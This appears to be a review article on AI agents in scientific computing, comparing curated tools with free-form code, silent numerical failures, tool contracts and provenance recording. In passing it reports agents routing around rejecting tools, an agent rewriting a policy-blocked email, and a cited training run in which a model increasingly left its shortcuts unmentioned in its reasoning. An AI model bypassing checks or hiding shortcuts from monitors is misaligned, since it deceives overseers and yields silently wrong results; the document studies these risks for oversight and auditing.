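Adamidis and colleagues built these tools for FORTHought, a platform that eleven researchers at a Greek research centre had used for about six months. Its main tool analyses photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a laser excites it. The tool is meant to reproduce the procedure one doctoral student developed over four years.

The student answered thirty questions about that procedure, and seven of the answers contradicted the first version of the tool. For example, it fitted the wrong shape of curve and measured the area under each peak, whereas the student used the peak's height. That version could have returned the same number every time without reproducing the student's analysis. The corrected tool agreed with the student's manual result to within 0.02.

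To test repeatability, the team gave the same data file and plain-language request to FORTHought and three commercial AI systems, four times each. The main result was the exponent b in the formula

I = a × Pᵇ

where I is the intensity of the emitted light, P is now the laser power and a is a constant.

| System | Valid runs | Exponent b | Largest variation in intensity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
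| FORTHought | 4 of 4 | 1.025 | Under 0.01% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001 to 1.025 | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | About 0.24, from invalid fits | Not applicable |

GPT-5.5 found one peak in its first run and two in each of the others, and it changed how it subtracted the background. Claude always found one peak, but usually the wrong one. Gemini missed a necessary unit conversion every time. FORTHought's output also varied slightly, with one run differing from two others by a digit in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient, so repeatability checks need a numerical tolerance.

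Claude would have looked more reliable than it was if judged only by the exponent. All of its values are within 0.027 of 1.025, and 0.027 is the uncertainty Adamidis and colleagues give for a separate check on the exponent. Only the intensities and the choice of peak show that Claude was often measuring something else.

This was a small test, with 16 runs on one dataset, and newer models have since replaced the three commercial ones. The comparison was also uneven, because the FORTHought tool already contained the student's procedure and had been developed for this kind of file, whereas the commercial systems had to work out a procedure from a short request. The test shows the value of fixing the procedure, but not that the procedure has to be in a tool. A saved script with the same steps might have been just as repeatable, but the team did not test one. Adamidis and colleagues also say that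 the results do not show free-form code to be inherently unrepeatable.

### Finding the fault

If a generated script gives a wrong runoff of 884 millimetres, the mistake could be on any line. With tool calls, the hydrologist has four possible causes to check: the wrong tool, the wrong arguments, the wrong order of calls or a fault in the tool itself. The first three can be checked in the log. If they are ruled out, the hydrologist can run the tool alone on a test record with a known answer. Unlike a fix to a generated script, which corrects one analysis, a fix to the tool reaches everyone who installs the new version.

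Separate steps also let an agent repeat only the part that failed. In the HEPTAPOD paper's worked example, an agent simulated a hypothetical particle, the leptoquark, at three different masses. One step groups the simulated particles into jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. The agent skipped this step for the third mass and tried to select the most energetic jets. The selection tool returned an error naming the missing file. The agent then grouped the particles for that mass and continued, without repeating the long simulations.

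This worked because the file that the missing step should have produced did not exist. If the folder had contained an old file with the same name, the tool might have accepted it. A checksum or a run number in the arguments would guard against that.

Menzo and colleagues also ran the leptoquark task ten times with their tools and ten times without them, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Agents without the tools received instructions for launching the same physics programs. All ten runs with the tools completed the simulation, and seven passed the final check, which required a plot and the correct value for each of the three masses. None of the runs without the tools passed this check.

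Much of this gap came from a weakness of the model. In nine of the ten runs without tools, it made formatting errors when it tried to pass whole scripts to the harness. According to the paper, tools should therefore add less capability to stronger models. In the three failures with tools, the agents had completed the whole chain of simulations and had calculated masses, but did not deliver a correct final result.

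On a computing cluster, a container or a data transfer, for example, may be at fault rather than the agent's choices or the tool. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents diagnose failures from the records of the job scheduler and the workflow manager, which runs a series of jobs in order. These records show the state of each job, which terminal output may not. In one case, a project to rebuild the image of the black hole M87 had two failed runs, then one with no failures. The evidence consists of such case studies, and the team has not measured how much work the approach saves.

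### Valid calls and valid science

Checking each call separately can't show whether the calls came in a sensible order. In dos Reis and Dravid's tests, a small local model passed between 12 and 15 of 15 tasks, and its failures came from putting steps in the wrong order. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry system of the same name that restricts the order of calls as well as checking each one. It uses a *typed execution graph*, a map in which arrows lead from each calculation to those that may follow it. After each calculation, a language model chooses one of the permitted next steps and supplies the inputs, which the software checks before continuing.

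For example, one task required the energy of a molecule in its most stable shape. After the software had adjusted the positions of the atoms, the model chose to calculate the molecule's vibrations, an optional step, to check whether the shape was stable. If the check fails, the graph has a path for correcting the shape and trying again.

Bai and colleagues distinguish three things that such a system might establish:

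- *Structural validity* means that the data and arguments match their schemas. Software can check this automatically.
- *Procedural verifiability* means that someone can compare the steps the agent took with a written protocol. This requires a record of the run.
- *Scientific validity* means that the evidence and its interpretation answer the research question. Judging this takes knowledge of the subject.

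The hydrologist's call with the neighbouring gauge is structurally valid, and anyone can use the log to verify that the tool followed its procedure, but the answer is for the wrong river. Similarly, in El Agente Gráfico's tests, GPT-4.1 was asked to study cycloalkanes, a family of ring-shaped molecules, but frequently produced cycloalkenes, which have a double bond in the ring. Cycloalkenes are also real molecules, so the software could calculate their properties without raising an error.

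Once someone has noticed such a mistake, they can sometimes turn it into an automatic check. Bai and colleagues asked two agents, El Agente Gráfico and Claude Code, to build workflows that compared published measurements of porous crystals with calculations from crystal-structure files. While working on five practice papers, El Agente Gráfico found that two files had swapped contents. Each file was valid and would have given a plausible surface area for the wrong material. The agent added a check that the file matched the material in the paper. On three new papers, this check caught another mix-up, which Claude Code's workflow missed. Each agent made only one attempt, so the result doesn't show which is generally better.

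The system's main benchmark consisted of six university-level chemistry exercises, each at two levels of difficulty. El Agente Gráfico scored 90.9%, and the group's previous system scored 88.3% using the same language model. The difference in scores means little because people marked the older system and an AI model marked the newer one. But the average cost per task fell by 80%, from $4.67 to $0.92, and the average time fell from about 30 minutes to under seven.

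Typed graphs did not make the agent's results fully repeatable. With GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, the agent had a 99% chance of succeeding in at least one of three runs, but a 54% chance of succeeding in all three. Success required a perfect numerical score and a score above 90% from the AI marker, so some failures may have been in the explanation and not the calculation.

### Contracts for units and conventions

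Two correct tools can give a wrong result together. Suppose one tool returns annual rainfall for calendar years and another returns annual runoff for water years, which in many countries start in October. A third tool subtracts runoff from rainfall to estimate evaporation. Both inputs are in millimetres, and the tool's schema accepts them. The estimate for a single year could be badly wrong because the rainfall and runoff cover different twelve-month periods.

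Menzo and colleagues propose that each tool also have a *scientific contract*, a machine-readable statement of what its inputs must mean and its outputs will mean. In their example, a schema specifies only that an argument is a decimal number, while a contract specifies that it is a mass, in a stated unit and frame of reference, calculated to a stated level of approximation. A contract could have caught the wrong unit of speed in the niobium impact simulations if the scripts had declared which unit they used.

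A program called a compatibility resolver would compare the contracts whenever one tool passes data to another. It would classify each pair in one of four ways, shown here for the evaporation calculation:

| Classification | Example |
|---|---|
| Compatible | Rainfall and runoff both cover water years |
| Convertible | Rainfall covers calendar years, but a registered tool can regroup its monthly totals |
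| Incompatible | Rainfall covers calendar years and only annual totals exist |
| Unresolved | The rainfall tool does not state which kind of year it uses |

If the agent chooses the kind of year through an argument, the system would attach that choice to the output file and check it again at the next step. The model and the researcher would see only the mismatches, possible conversions and open questions, so the model would not have to read every contract.

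Menzo and colleagues propose this system but report no test of it. They say that no shared system of this kind yet exists for agents in particle physics. Scientists would have to agree on a vocabulary and keep it up to date, and earlier attempts to record such information in the field have proved hard to maintain. A contract can also contain mistakes. If the rainfall tool's author declares the wrong kind of year, the resolver will approve the wrong combination.

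### What MCP leaves open

Developers often offer curated tools through MCP, but using MCP doesn't make a tool curated. The protocol standardises how a harness finds a tool, calls it and receives the result. It doesn't require anyone to have tested the tool's science, and it allows an argument to contain a whole program. One example in the specification is a tool that accepts any database query as text.

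MathWorks' *Releasing the MATLAB MCP Core Server on GitHub* (2025) describes a server that lets a language model run code in MATLAB, the company's program for numerical work, which many engineers and scientists use. When a user asks for a linear regression, the model writes the code and then calls evaluate_matlab_code, one of the server's five MCP tools, which runs the code and returns the output. The call may match its schema even if the code drops every winter reading. By Menzo and colleagues' classification, this is free-form code generation, and MathWorks accordingly advises users to review all generated code. The company's separate toolkit for Simulink, its simulation software, adds narrower tools for tasks such as reading a Simulink model's structure, changing its blocks and running a simulation.

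An agent that has both curated tools and a tool for running its own code can bypass the curated ones. Adamidis and colleagues warn that models respond to an error by looking for another way to finish the task, which in science can produce a silent failure. If the runoff tool rejects "drop", the agent may write a script that drops the days anyway. The hydrologist's institute could prevent this by removing the code-running tool from tasks that the curated tools cover. If the agent needs to write code for other work, such as an unusual plot, the harness can give that code the curated tool's results as read-only files and label any new numbers as the output of unreviewed code.

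## Whether curated layers reduce errors, and what they cost

Stopping an agent from writing its own code is worthwhile only if the agent then makes fewer mistakes. The most direct test comes from the hydrologist's own field. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, April 2026) describes ESFlow, in which a language model plans an analysis but writes none of its code, and compares it with free-form code generation.

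### The ESFlow experiment

ESFlow analyses output from E3SM, a computer model of the Earth system, and has 24 tools for data on rivers and land. Each tool is a Python function with 10 to 15 extra lines that state its name, inputs, default values and outputs. A program gathers these descriptions into a catalogue. The language model reads the catalogue along with the scientist's request, then writes a workflow, a short text file that lists the tools to run, their arguments and how the output of one step feeds into another. An ordinary program, the engine, checks each step against the catalogue and runs the steps in order. If one fails, the engine skips every later step that depends on it. A typical workflow has about 15 lines and runs hundreds or thousands of lines of existing code.

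The team set seven tasks. The shortest took three steps and summarised the flow of six rivers. The longest took 23 steps and compared simulated with observed rainfall, evaporation and runoff in six basins. Six language models attempted each task four times under each of two conditions, giving 168 runs per condition. In the tool condition, the model received the catalogue and wrote a workflow. In the free-form condition, it received the same information about datasets, variables and grids, and wrote a complete Python script. In both conditions, the model had one attempt per run and could not execute anything first.

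Zhou and colleagues compared each run with reference results from workflows they had written by hand and inspected. A run counted as a success if its final numerical files matched the reference bit for bit and it had drawn every plot. It counted as a silent failure if the output looked plausible but the numbers differed, and as an obvious failure if any expert would have rejected the output. For example, one script gave the Amazon and the much drier Orange River basin identical rainfall. A run counted as a crash if it stopped early or left out a required file.

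The team then tried to fix the crashed runs by sending the error message, the original request and the failed file back to the same model, for up to three rounds. Runs that had not crashed kept their grades.

| Outcome | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repair | Free-form, first attempt | Free-form, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
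| Obvious failure | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

A scientist can discard crashes and obvious failures, so what matters most is how many of the remaining results are wrong:

share of plausible results that are wrong = silent failures ÷ (successes + silent failures)

On the first attempt, 8 of 145 plausible results (5.5%) were wrong with tools, compared with 27 of 36 (75%) with free-form code. After repair, 8 of 151 (5.3%) were wrong with tools and 66 of 81 (81%) without. Repair only slightly increased the share of plausible free-form results that were wrong, but it more than doubled the number of plausible results. Of the 61 scripts that no longer crashed, 6 were correct, 39 were silently wrong and 16 were obviously wrong.

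### Why repair left the mistakes in place

A script that crashes can also contain a mistake that would have made its numbers wrong. For example, many scripts crashed because E3SM's calendar has no leap years and the Python code expected ordinary dates. Fixing the dates let these scripts finish, and any mistakes in their methods then reached the output. Some repairs may also have introduced new mistakes. After repair, the number of free-form runs that failed mainly because of the choice or combination of methods rose from 5 to 34, and the number that failed mainly because of averaging or weighting rose from 24 to 36. Revision helped far more on the econometric tasks described earlier, probably because statistics packages already supply tested commands for much of the method.

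In ESFlow, the tools themselves convert units, weight by area and average over time, and no run with tools got any of these wrong. All eight silent failures came from one small model, o4-mini, which gave valid tools the wrong arguments. In most of these runs, the request covered 1985–1989 and the model passed the list [1985, 1989], so the tool loaded two years instead of five. This raised no error for the model to repair.

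Different models often made the same mistake in their free-form code. On the simplest task, five of the six averaged daily river flows into monthly ones before looking for extremes, which hides a flood that lasts only a few days. On another, several models converted simulated evaporation from millimetres per second to millimetres per day but not the observations. Zhou and colleagues call such choices "reasonable" defaults. The models may share them because they learned from similar public code. A scientist who asked a second model to check the first might therefore get the same wrong result from both.

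GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 were the strongest of the six models. With tools, they succeeded on 83 of 84 first attempts, and on all 84 after repair. With free-form code, they accounted for 26 of the 39 silent failures that repair added. Zhou and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes repaired code more convincing but not more correct. Another explanation is that the weaker models got fewer scripts to run, so fewer could fail silently.

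### Doubts about the size of the effect

The grading favoured the tools because the reference results came from ESFlow workflows, so an agent that chose the right tools and arguments would match them automatically. A free-form script could use an equally good method, or add numbers in a different order, and still fail to match bit for bit. In the public review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (2026), an anonymous referee asked whether the team had allowed any numerical tolerance and had checked each silent failure for harmless differences.

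The team's own analysis partly answers this, because it traced 24 of the 27 silent failures on the first attempt to units, weighting or method. But some of those failures are debatable. According to the paper's summary, the simplest task asked for "summary statistics" of river flow without specifying daily values, so monthly averages were arguably a reasonable reading.

The same referee asked how the team had validated its tools. If a tool contains a mistake, the reference result contains it too, and the benchmark counts the matching answer as a success. The referee also asked whether the free-form scripts could call the tested tools. According to the paper, the scripts had to do the analysis themselves. The experiment therefore gave the model tested code and took away its ability to write new code at the same time. A third condition, in which the model wrote Python that called the tested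 functions, would have separated the effects of these two changes.

Ning and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind in their experiment on ready-made scientific checks. Agents repaired 15 of 16 programs when they could call the checks through a dedicated command, 15 when they received the checks' source code to run in ordinary Python, and 13 when they had only written requirements. The comparison is too small to settle whether tested code has to come as a separate tool, but it gives no evidence that it does.

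The free-form condition was also much weaker than a coding agent in ordinary use. Common causes of the 111 crashes were wrong file paths, unexpected calendars and misread array shapes, which an agent can usually discover by opening the file. Stronger models have since appeared, and a current agent would almost certainly succeed more than 5% of the time. The experiment is better evidence of the kind of mistake tested tools prevent than of how many they would prevent today. Kuznetsov and colleagues, who use the result to argue for validated tools, note that the size of the effect comes from a single study.

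### Full coding agents against tool-based agents

Coding agents did better than tool-based ones in two other comparisons from 2026. *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 tasks in scientific visualisation, which turns data such as a simulated air flow or a medical scan into images. The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote scripts for the visualisation software, while the tool-based agents called predefined functions and each worked with only one program. An AI judge scored most of the results out of 100 against experts' criteria, and fixed rules scored the topology tasks, which concern features such as peaks and connections in the data.

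| Tasks | Tool-based agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code, same model | Tool-based agent, GPT-5.2 | Codex, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General visualisation in ParaView | 26.4 | 62.6 | 24.6 | 60.2 |
| Molecules | 60.2 | 61.5 | 45.7 | 62.3 |
| Biological images | 57.7 | 52.8 | 66.7 | 41.9 |
| Topology | 32.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 76.4 |
| Identifying unknown objects | 42.2 | 41.5 | 26.7 | 43.3 |

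The tools did best on biological images, where they covered most of the operations the tasks required, according to Ai and colleagues. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool-based agent used 1.6 million input tokens on these tasks, compared with 8.6 million for Claude Code. But its lead in quality was clear only with GPT-5.2. With Sonnet, the five-point difference in quality was smaller than the variation between repeats, and Claude Code produced an acceptable result more often (in 70% of attempts, compared with 64%).

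Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, ran 15 of the ParaView tasks ten times with each agent. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code scored 66 and the tool-based ParaView-MCP scored 30, but Claude Code read more than twice as many tokens per task. ParaView-MCP's scores also varied more from trial to trial, although the paper describes tool-based agents as more stable. Vonderhorst and colleagues caution that the agents differ in several ways, such as how they plan, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tools alone. The tasks also came from SciVisAgentBench, so this is not an independent confirmation.

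These results are compatible with ESFlow's. A missing streamline or a badly placed camera is visible in an image, but a missing land weighting is not. An ESFlow tool also carries out a complete scientific step, such as calculating a basin's water budget, whereas a tool that operates visualisation software leaves more of the method to the agent. Neither visualisation study counted silent numerical errors, so neither tested the main benefit Zhou and colleagues found.

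Giving an agent fewer tools does not seem to improve accuracy in itself. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Hong Yang (2026) limited Claude Code and Codex to a single tool that ran code. On general software tasks, the restricted agents passed about as often as agents with more tools, usually at equal or lower cost. Specialisation is not enough either. In the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), Julius AI, which is built for data analysis, did no better overall than Claude Code. ESFlow's advantage probably came from the tested methods inside its tools.

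### What curated layers cost

A catalogue covers only the analyses its developers anticipated. ESFlow has no tools for the atmosphere, the ocean or sea ice. Zhou and colleagues found that when a request falls outside the catalogue, some models still build a workflow from the available tools, and that workflow may answer a different question. The workflow format also has no conditional steps, so it cannot express an instruction such as "if more than ten days are missing, estimate them; otherwise drop them".

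A model can still pass valid but wrong arguments, and the [1985, 1989] error could also happen in reverse. If a scientist asked for extremes in 1985 and 1989 only, a model might request all five years, and the average would smooth out the extremes. Separate arguments for the first and last year, as in the runoff tool in the previous section, leave less room for either misreading.

Larger toolsets give a model more ways to go wrong. In *TerraBench* (2026), a test of Earth-system analysis, agents had eight families of tools, including ones for weather records, satellite images, maps and simulations. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that agents on its 403 tasks were much better at choosing the right tool than at getting an acceptable number. More than 84% of the numerical results fell outside the permitted tolerance, and a main cause was wrong arguments, such as the wrong region or period. ESFlow's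 low rate of silent failure may therefore depend on its small catalogue, in which the average tool has fewer than four parameters.

Correct tools can also produce an invalid comparison. Kuznetsov and colleagues audited 28 incidents involving their own group's agents. In one, the software calculated the difference between a model's projection of the future and a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a different model. It presented the difference as climate change, but the difference also included the projection model's bias. Both datasets were sound, and a tested subtraction tool would have run without an error.

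Weaker models make mistakes with long catalogues. ESFlow's is about 7,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern model's prompt, yet the small model Phi-4 failed the simplest task by giving a wrong file path. During development, the catalogue listed several evaporation datasets without the names of their internal variables, and every model tested chose the wrong variable. The team fixed this by keeping one dataset for each quantity and adding the variable's name, but scientists lost access to the other datasets. Menzo and colleagues suggest keeping a large registry and giving each agent only a named selection for its task, with recorded versions.

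The tools also need maintenance. ESFlow's 24 tools contain about 5,000 lines of Python and work only with E3SM, so another climate model would need adapted versions. If E3SM renames a variable or changes its output format, a tool may keep running and return wrong numbers, which is the failure it was meant to prevent. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying each version of the tools to a specific E3SM release and rerunning tests with known answers, but both take continuing work. Writing good descriptions also takes work. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that making one archive's data searchable in ordinary language meant rewriting 1,768 terse descriptions of variables, experiments and models. They argue that institutions should fund and credit this labour.

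A mistake in a shared tool can affect every study that uses it. If the runoff tool used the wrong basin area for one gauge, every paper that relied on it for that river would repeat the error, and their results would seem to confirm one another. Free-form code doesn't remove this risk, since different models can make the same mistake. But a shared tool has version numbers, so once someone finds the mistake, the maintainer can identify the affected studies if the researchers recorded which version they used.

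### Checking the code an agent still writes

Some systems let the agent write code but check what the code does with the data. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which gives an agent eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a database query. The agent can write its own queries and Python, but it must declare the inputs of each operation. The software around the agent records the result of each operation and uses that record to check later operations.

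For example, suppose the agent wants the rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Ordinary code would return an empty table and carry on. RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the values that do occur. It does this only if the agent has already obtained a complete list:

number of different values listed = number of different values in the column

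If the agent has seen only the first few rows, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" could still appear in the rest. RADAR also checks how queries combine tables. One agent without RADAR, asked to place two top-five rankings side by side, paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced 25 rows. RADAR stops such a query and requests a rule for matching the rows.

Yan and colleagues tested RADAR on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks, on topics including astronomy, wildfires and finance. They compared it with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly checks its own plan and results, and used the same language model for both. With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289 and unanswered tasks fell from 84 to 24. The share of delivered answers that were silently wrong fell from 41.8% to 28.1%.

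RADAR also differs from DS-STAR in how it finds and records relevant data, so the team switched off its parts one at a time. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the checks, feedback and repairs, and to 409 without the initial inspection of the data. On the benchmark with the scientific topics, running 104 tasks cost $1.16 with RADAR and $3.47 with DS-STAR.

The improvement was uneven. Errors in transforming data, such as bad table joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in choosing the data or the scope of the analysis fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, because software can compare a query with a table more easily than with the scientist's intention. When the agent inspected the column in the hydrologist's record, RADAR could report how many days were blank, but the agent would still decide whether to drop them.

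Other systems supply tested code for the steps that most often go wrong. The agent in *CMIP-Forge* (2026) writes its own climate analyses in a Python session that already contains audited functions for tasks such as computing area-weighted averages and handling winters that run from December into the next year. Another program checks each block of code before it runs. But supplying the right material doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. In one of the incidents Kuznetsov and colleagues audited, the agent found the correct file of grid-cell areas but didn't use it.

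Written guidance takes even less work to add because it needs no new software, but the agent can ignore it. *SciVisAgentSkills* (2026) reports that instructions for particular visualisation programs improved the average performance of general coding agents.

A simulator can also do some of the checking. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) presents JutulGPT, an agent that writes code for a simulator of fluid flow through underground rock. The simulator completes a run only if its equations converge and the error in mass conservation is below a set limit. That is a much stronger test than an exit code of 0, but a physically possible simulation may not be the one the user wanted. JutulGPT logs the assumptions it makes when a request is vague, but not the defaults the simulator fills in when the agent leaves a setting out. Curated tools with default values can have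 the same problem, so their output should list every setting, including those the agent didn't specify.

### Turning exploratory code into tools

At the start of a project, scientists often don't know which method they will need, so nobody can build the right tool in advance. Menzo and colleagues recommend free-form code while a method is still changing. Once part of the work has settled, developers can test it, give it a fixed interface and version, and offer it to agents as a tool. Menzo and colleagues expect such tools to remain useful as models improve, because tool calls will still be easier to audit than new code.

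The hydrologist could first let an agent try several ways of estimating river flow under ice, in a sandbox and on copies of the data. The hydrologist would then compare the estimates with hand measurements from past winters and choose one method. A programmer, or another agent, would turn it into a function with few arguments. Zhou and colleagues think language models can draft such functions well, and that a few tests are usually enough because each function does only one thing.

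That may be optimistic. When Ning and colleagues prepared checks for seven further tasks, the checks caught all seven faults that the team had planted but flagged only one of the seven faulty programs that agents had written. Tests for a new tool should therefore include mistakes from real runs, such as the script that dropped the winter days, and someone other than the tool's author should supply some of the expected answers.

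Promoting a script to a tool saves time only if people repeat the work. Suppose a new runoff script takes two hours to review properly, and the tool takes 30 hours to build and test. If checking a tool call takes half an hour, each use saves an hour and a half, so it takes 20 uses to recover the 30 hours, or more once maintenance is included. An institute that runs the calculation for every basin would soon reach that point.

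Menzo and colleagues have not tested this approach as a whole, and it leaves open who decides when a method is ready. A promoted tool may also have to become a draft again. For example, if the river archive changes how it marks ice, the institute should withdraw the runoff tool and return to reviewed, free-form code until a new version passes the tests.

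## How an agent's actions are recorded

A reviewer may later ask how an agent got a result, such as the hydrologist's 884 millimetres, whether the agent used curated tools or wrote its own code. The agent's closing *summary* is a message the model wrote about its own work. The *trace* is the harness's time-ordered log of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. A *provenance record* links each file and number to the steps and inputs that produced it.

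| The reviewer's question | Summary | Trace | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent drop any days? | Only if the model mentioned it | Yes, in one line of the third script | Yes, if the record includes the script |
| Which discharge file did it use? | Probably no answer | The archive's address, and the data if the harness kept them | The exact file, if the record holds a copy or checksum |
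| Which other results used that file? | No answer | No answer beyond this session | Every result linked to the file |
| Was it right to drop the days? | Needs a hydrologist | Needs a hydrologist | Needs a hydrologist |

Software can compare a summary with the trace. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt lists facts such as the number of results. If the model reports five results and the receipt lists three, the harness detects the mismatch. It also detects calls that the model invented or left out. The runoff summary would pass the comparison of numbers because the third script did return 884.

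### What a sufficient record holds

For someone else to follow and rerun the work, the record needs at least the following:

- **Data:** the exact discharge file, or its version number and checksum
- **Code:** all three scripts, including the two that crashed
- **Environment:** a lock file or container, and the type of hardware
- **Model:** its exact version and settings, and the version of the harness
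- **Prompts:** the hydrologist's request and everything the harness added to it
- **Tool calls:** the full arguments and results, including error messages
- **Outputs:** the runoff figure, the plot and the closing message
- **Failed and discarded runs:** analyses the agent tried and did not report
- **Human decisions:** what the hydrologist approved, corrected or refused

A log can mention every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database query but omits its text and the data it returned. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent was correcting a mistake or getting round the policy.

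Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on information the log never records, no number of log entries can show whether the agent followed the rule. For instance, if the hydrologist's institute requires approval for each download, the log needs a field for approvals.

Choices need a more detailed record than routine steps. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that a record of task B following task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. When a model makes the choice, Alnasir wants the record to include the model's version, its input, the rule or threshold it applied and the path the workflow then took.

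Records can also omit people's reasons for their decisions. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook that scientists and agents shared. Choosing which of several fitted curves to treat as the official one is a scientific decision, but the notebook had no field for the reason. In a seven-month audit, the reason appeared only in the free text of one agent's study.

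The record should also include discarded runs, such as the 99 models that each agent in the immigration study fitted but did not report. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes software that captures decisions and dead ends as researchers work, so they don't have to write them up separately.

### Provenance as a graph

PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, describes the history of a result in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing such as a dataset, a script or a chart. An *activity*, such as running a program, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

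*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the PROV standard with the example of Betty, a blogger who suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance record shows that one activity grouped a government dataset by region and another drew the chart. It also lists Derek, who was responsible for both, and the company he worked for. Betty can see where the mistake might have been introduced and whom to ask about it.

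The 884-millimetre result would make a small graph:

- 884 millimetres → *was generated by* → the third run
- The third run → *used* → the third script, the discharge file and the basin area
- The third run → *was associated with* → the AI agent
- The AI agent → *acted on behalf of* → the hydrologist
- The third script → *was derived from* → the second script
- The third script → *was generated by* → a call to the model
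- The call to the model → *used* → the error message about blank entries
- The error message → *was generated by* → the second run

The arrows point from each thing to what came before it. The reviewer can follow them from the result to the error message about blank entries and see that the agent changed its script in response. The trace contains the same events, but the reviewer would have to pick them out of a long log.

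PROV lets whoever keeps the record choose the level of detail. This graph treats the third run as a single activity, so the dropped days are visible only in the script. A more detailed graph would split the run into downloading, cleaning and calculating. The cleaned file would then be a separate entity, and the reviewer could see that it had fewer readings than the download. If the hydrologist later corrects the result to 789, the graph gains a new entity marked as a revision of the old one, and 884 stays in the record.

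### Recording prompts and decisions

The general standard has no specific terms for prompts or model replies. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. Each call to a model is recorded as an activity that uses a prompt and a named model with its settings, and generates a response. Each use of a tool is also an activity, linked to any model call it relied on. The agent's decision is an entity that later activities can use. The record can also include where each task ran and how much computing power it used.

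Flowcept, an open-source provenance program, records an agent's actions during the run. A programmer adds one line above the code of each MCP tool and sends calls to the model through a small recording program. Flowcept then saves each tool's arguments and results, along with the prompts, replies and model settings.

The team tried this on a workflow that imitated one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent is meant to help control a metal 3D printer. It spanned three kinds of computing:

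1. Edge devices, which are computers beside the printer, collect sensor readings for each layer of metal.
2. A supercomputer uses the readings to predict the effect of different control choices on the coming layers, and scores each choice.
3. The agent sends the scores to GPT-4o, a model running in the cloud, and chooses a setting based on the reply.

Each decision influences the next, so one bad choice could affect the rest of the print, which may have thousands of layers. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not yet finished.

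Souza and colleagues present five queries that the resulting graph can answer. One retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision about the second layer. Another traces a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to the layers it affected. This shows that one graph can connect events on all three kinds of computer. The paper doesn't report how often the recorder missed a link or how much it slowed the work. The first version saved only the agent's name and identifier, although the model can also store the versions of the agent's tools.

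This kind of recording suits curated tools because their arguments and results are well defined. A tool that runs any script the agent writes is harder to record. The recorder would save the script and the returned output, but files that the script opened or changed would need separate monitoring.

One of the five queries retrieves the model's response as the reasoning behind a decision. A model's written reasoning is useful for finding things to check, but it's weak evidence of what the model did, because the model can leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text itself. During that run, the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. For the runoff result, the line of code that drops blank days is better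 evidence than any explanation of it.

### Rebuilding the graph from a log

Many agents have already run without a provenance recorder. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that builds a graph afterwards from an ordinary trace. It first looks for exact matches. If one tool call returned a file called discharge.csv and a later call names that file, AgentTrails links the two:

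link output e to later call c if (identifiers of e) ∩ (references in c) ≠ ∅

The identifiers can be filenames, web addresses or storage numbers. The symbols mean that the two sets share at least one item.

AgentTrails then looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as a value or column name that appears in both places, and stores these as candidate links. A language model may propose changes to the graph, and ordinary software rejects any that refer to missing items or put a cause after its effect. The graph keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so a reviewer can tell which connections are guesses.

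In one example, the prototype processed an agent's calculation for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log listed the tool calls in order. The graph showed that several quantities fed into one constant, which the agent then used in two further calculations. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces for testing. They call the first results promising but give no accuracy figure.

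Recording an agent's actions during the run is better when a laboratory can plan for it, because the software records each input and output directly. Reconstructing the actions afterwards from logs requires no changes to the agent and works on old logs, but it can't recover what the logs left out. For example, two steps may both name discharge.csv, but even this exact match can mislead if the agent overwrote the file between the steps and the log has no checksum.

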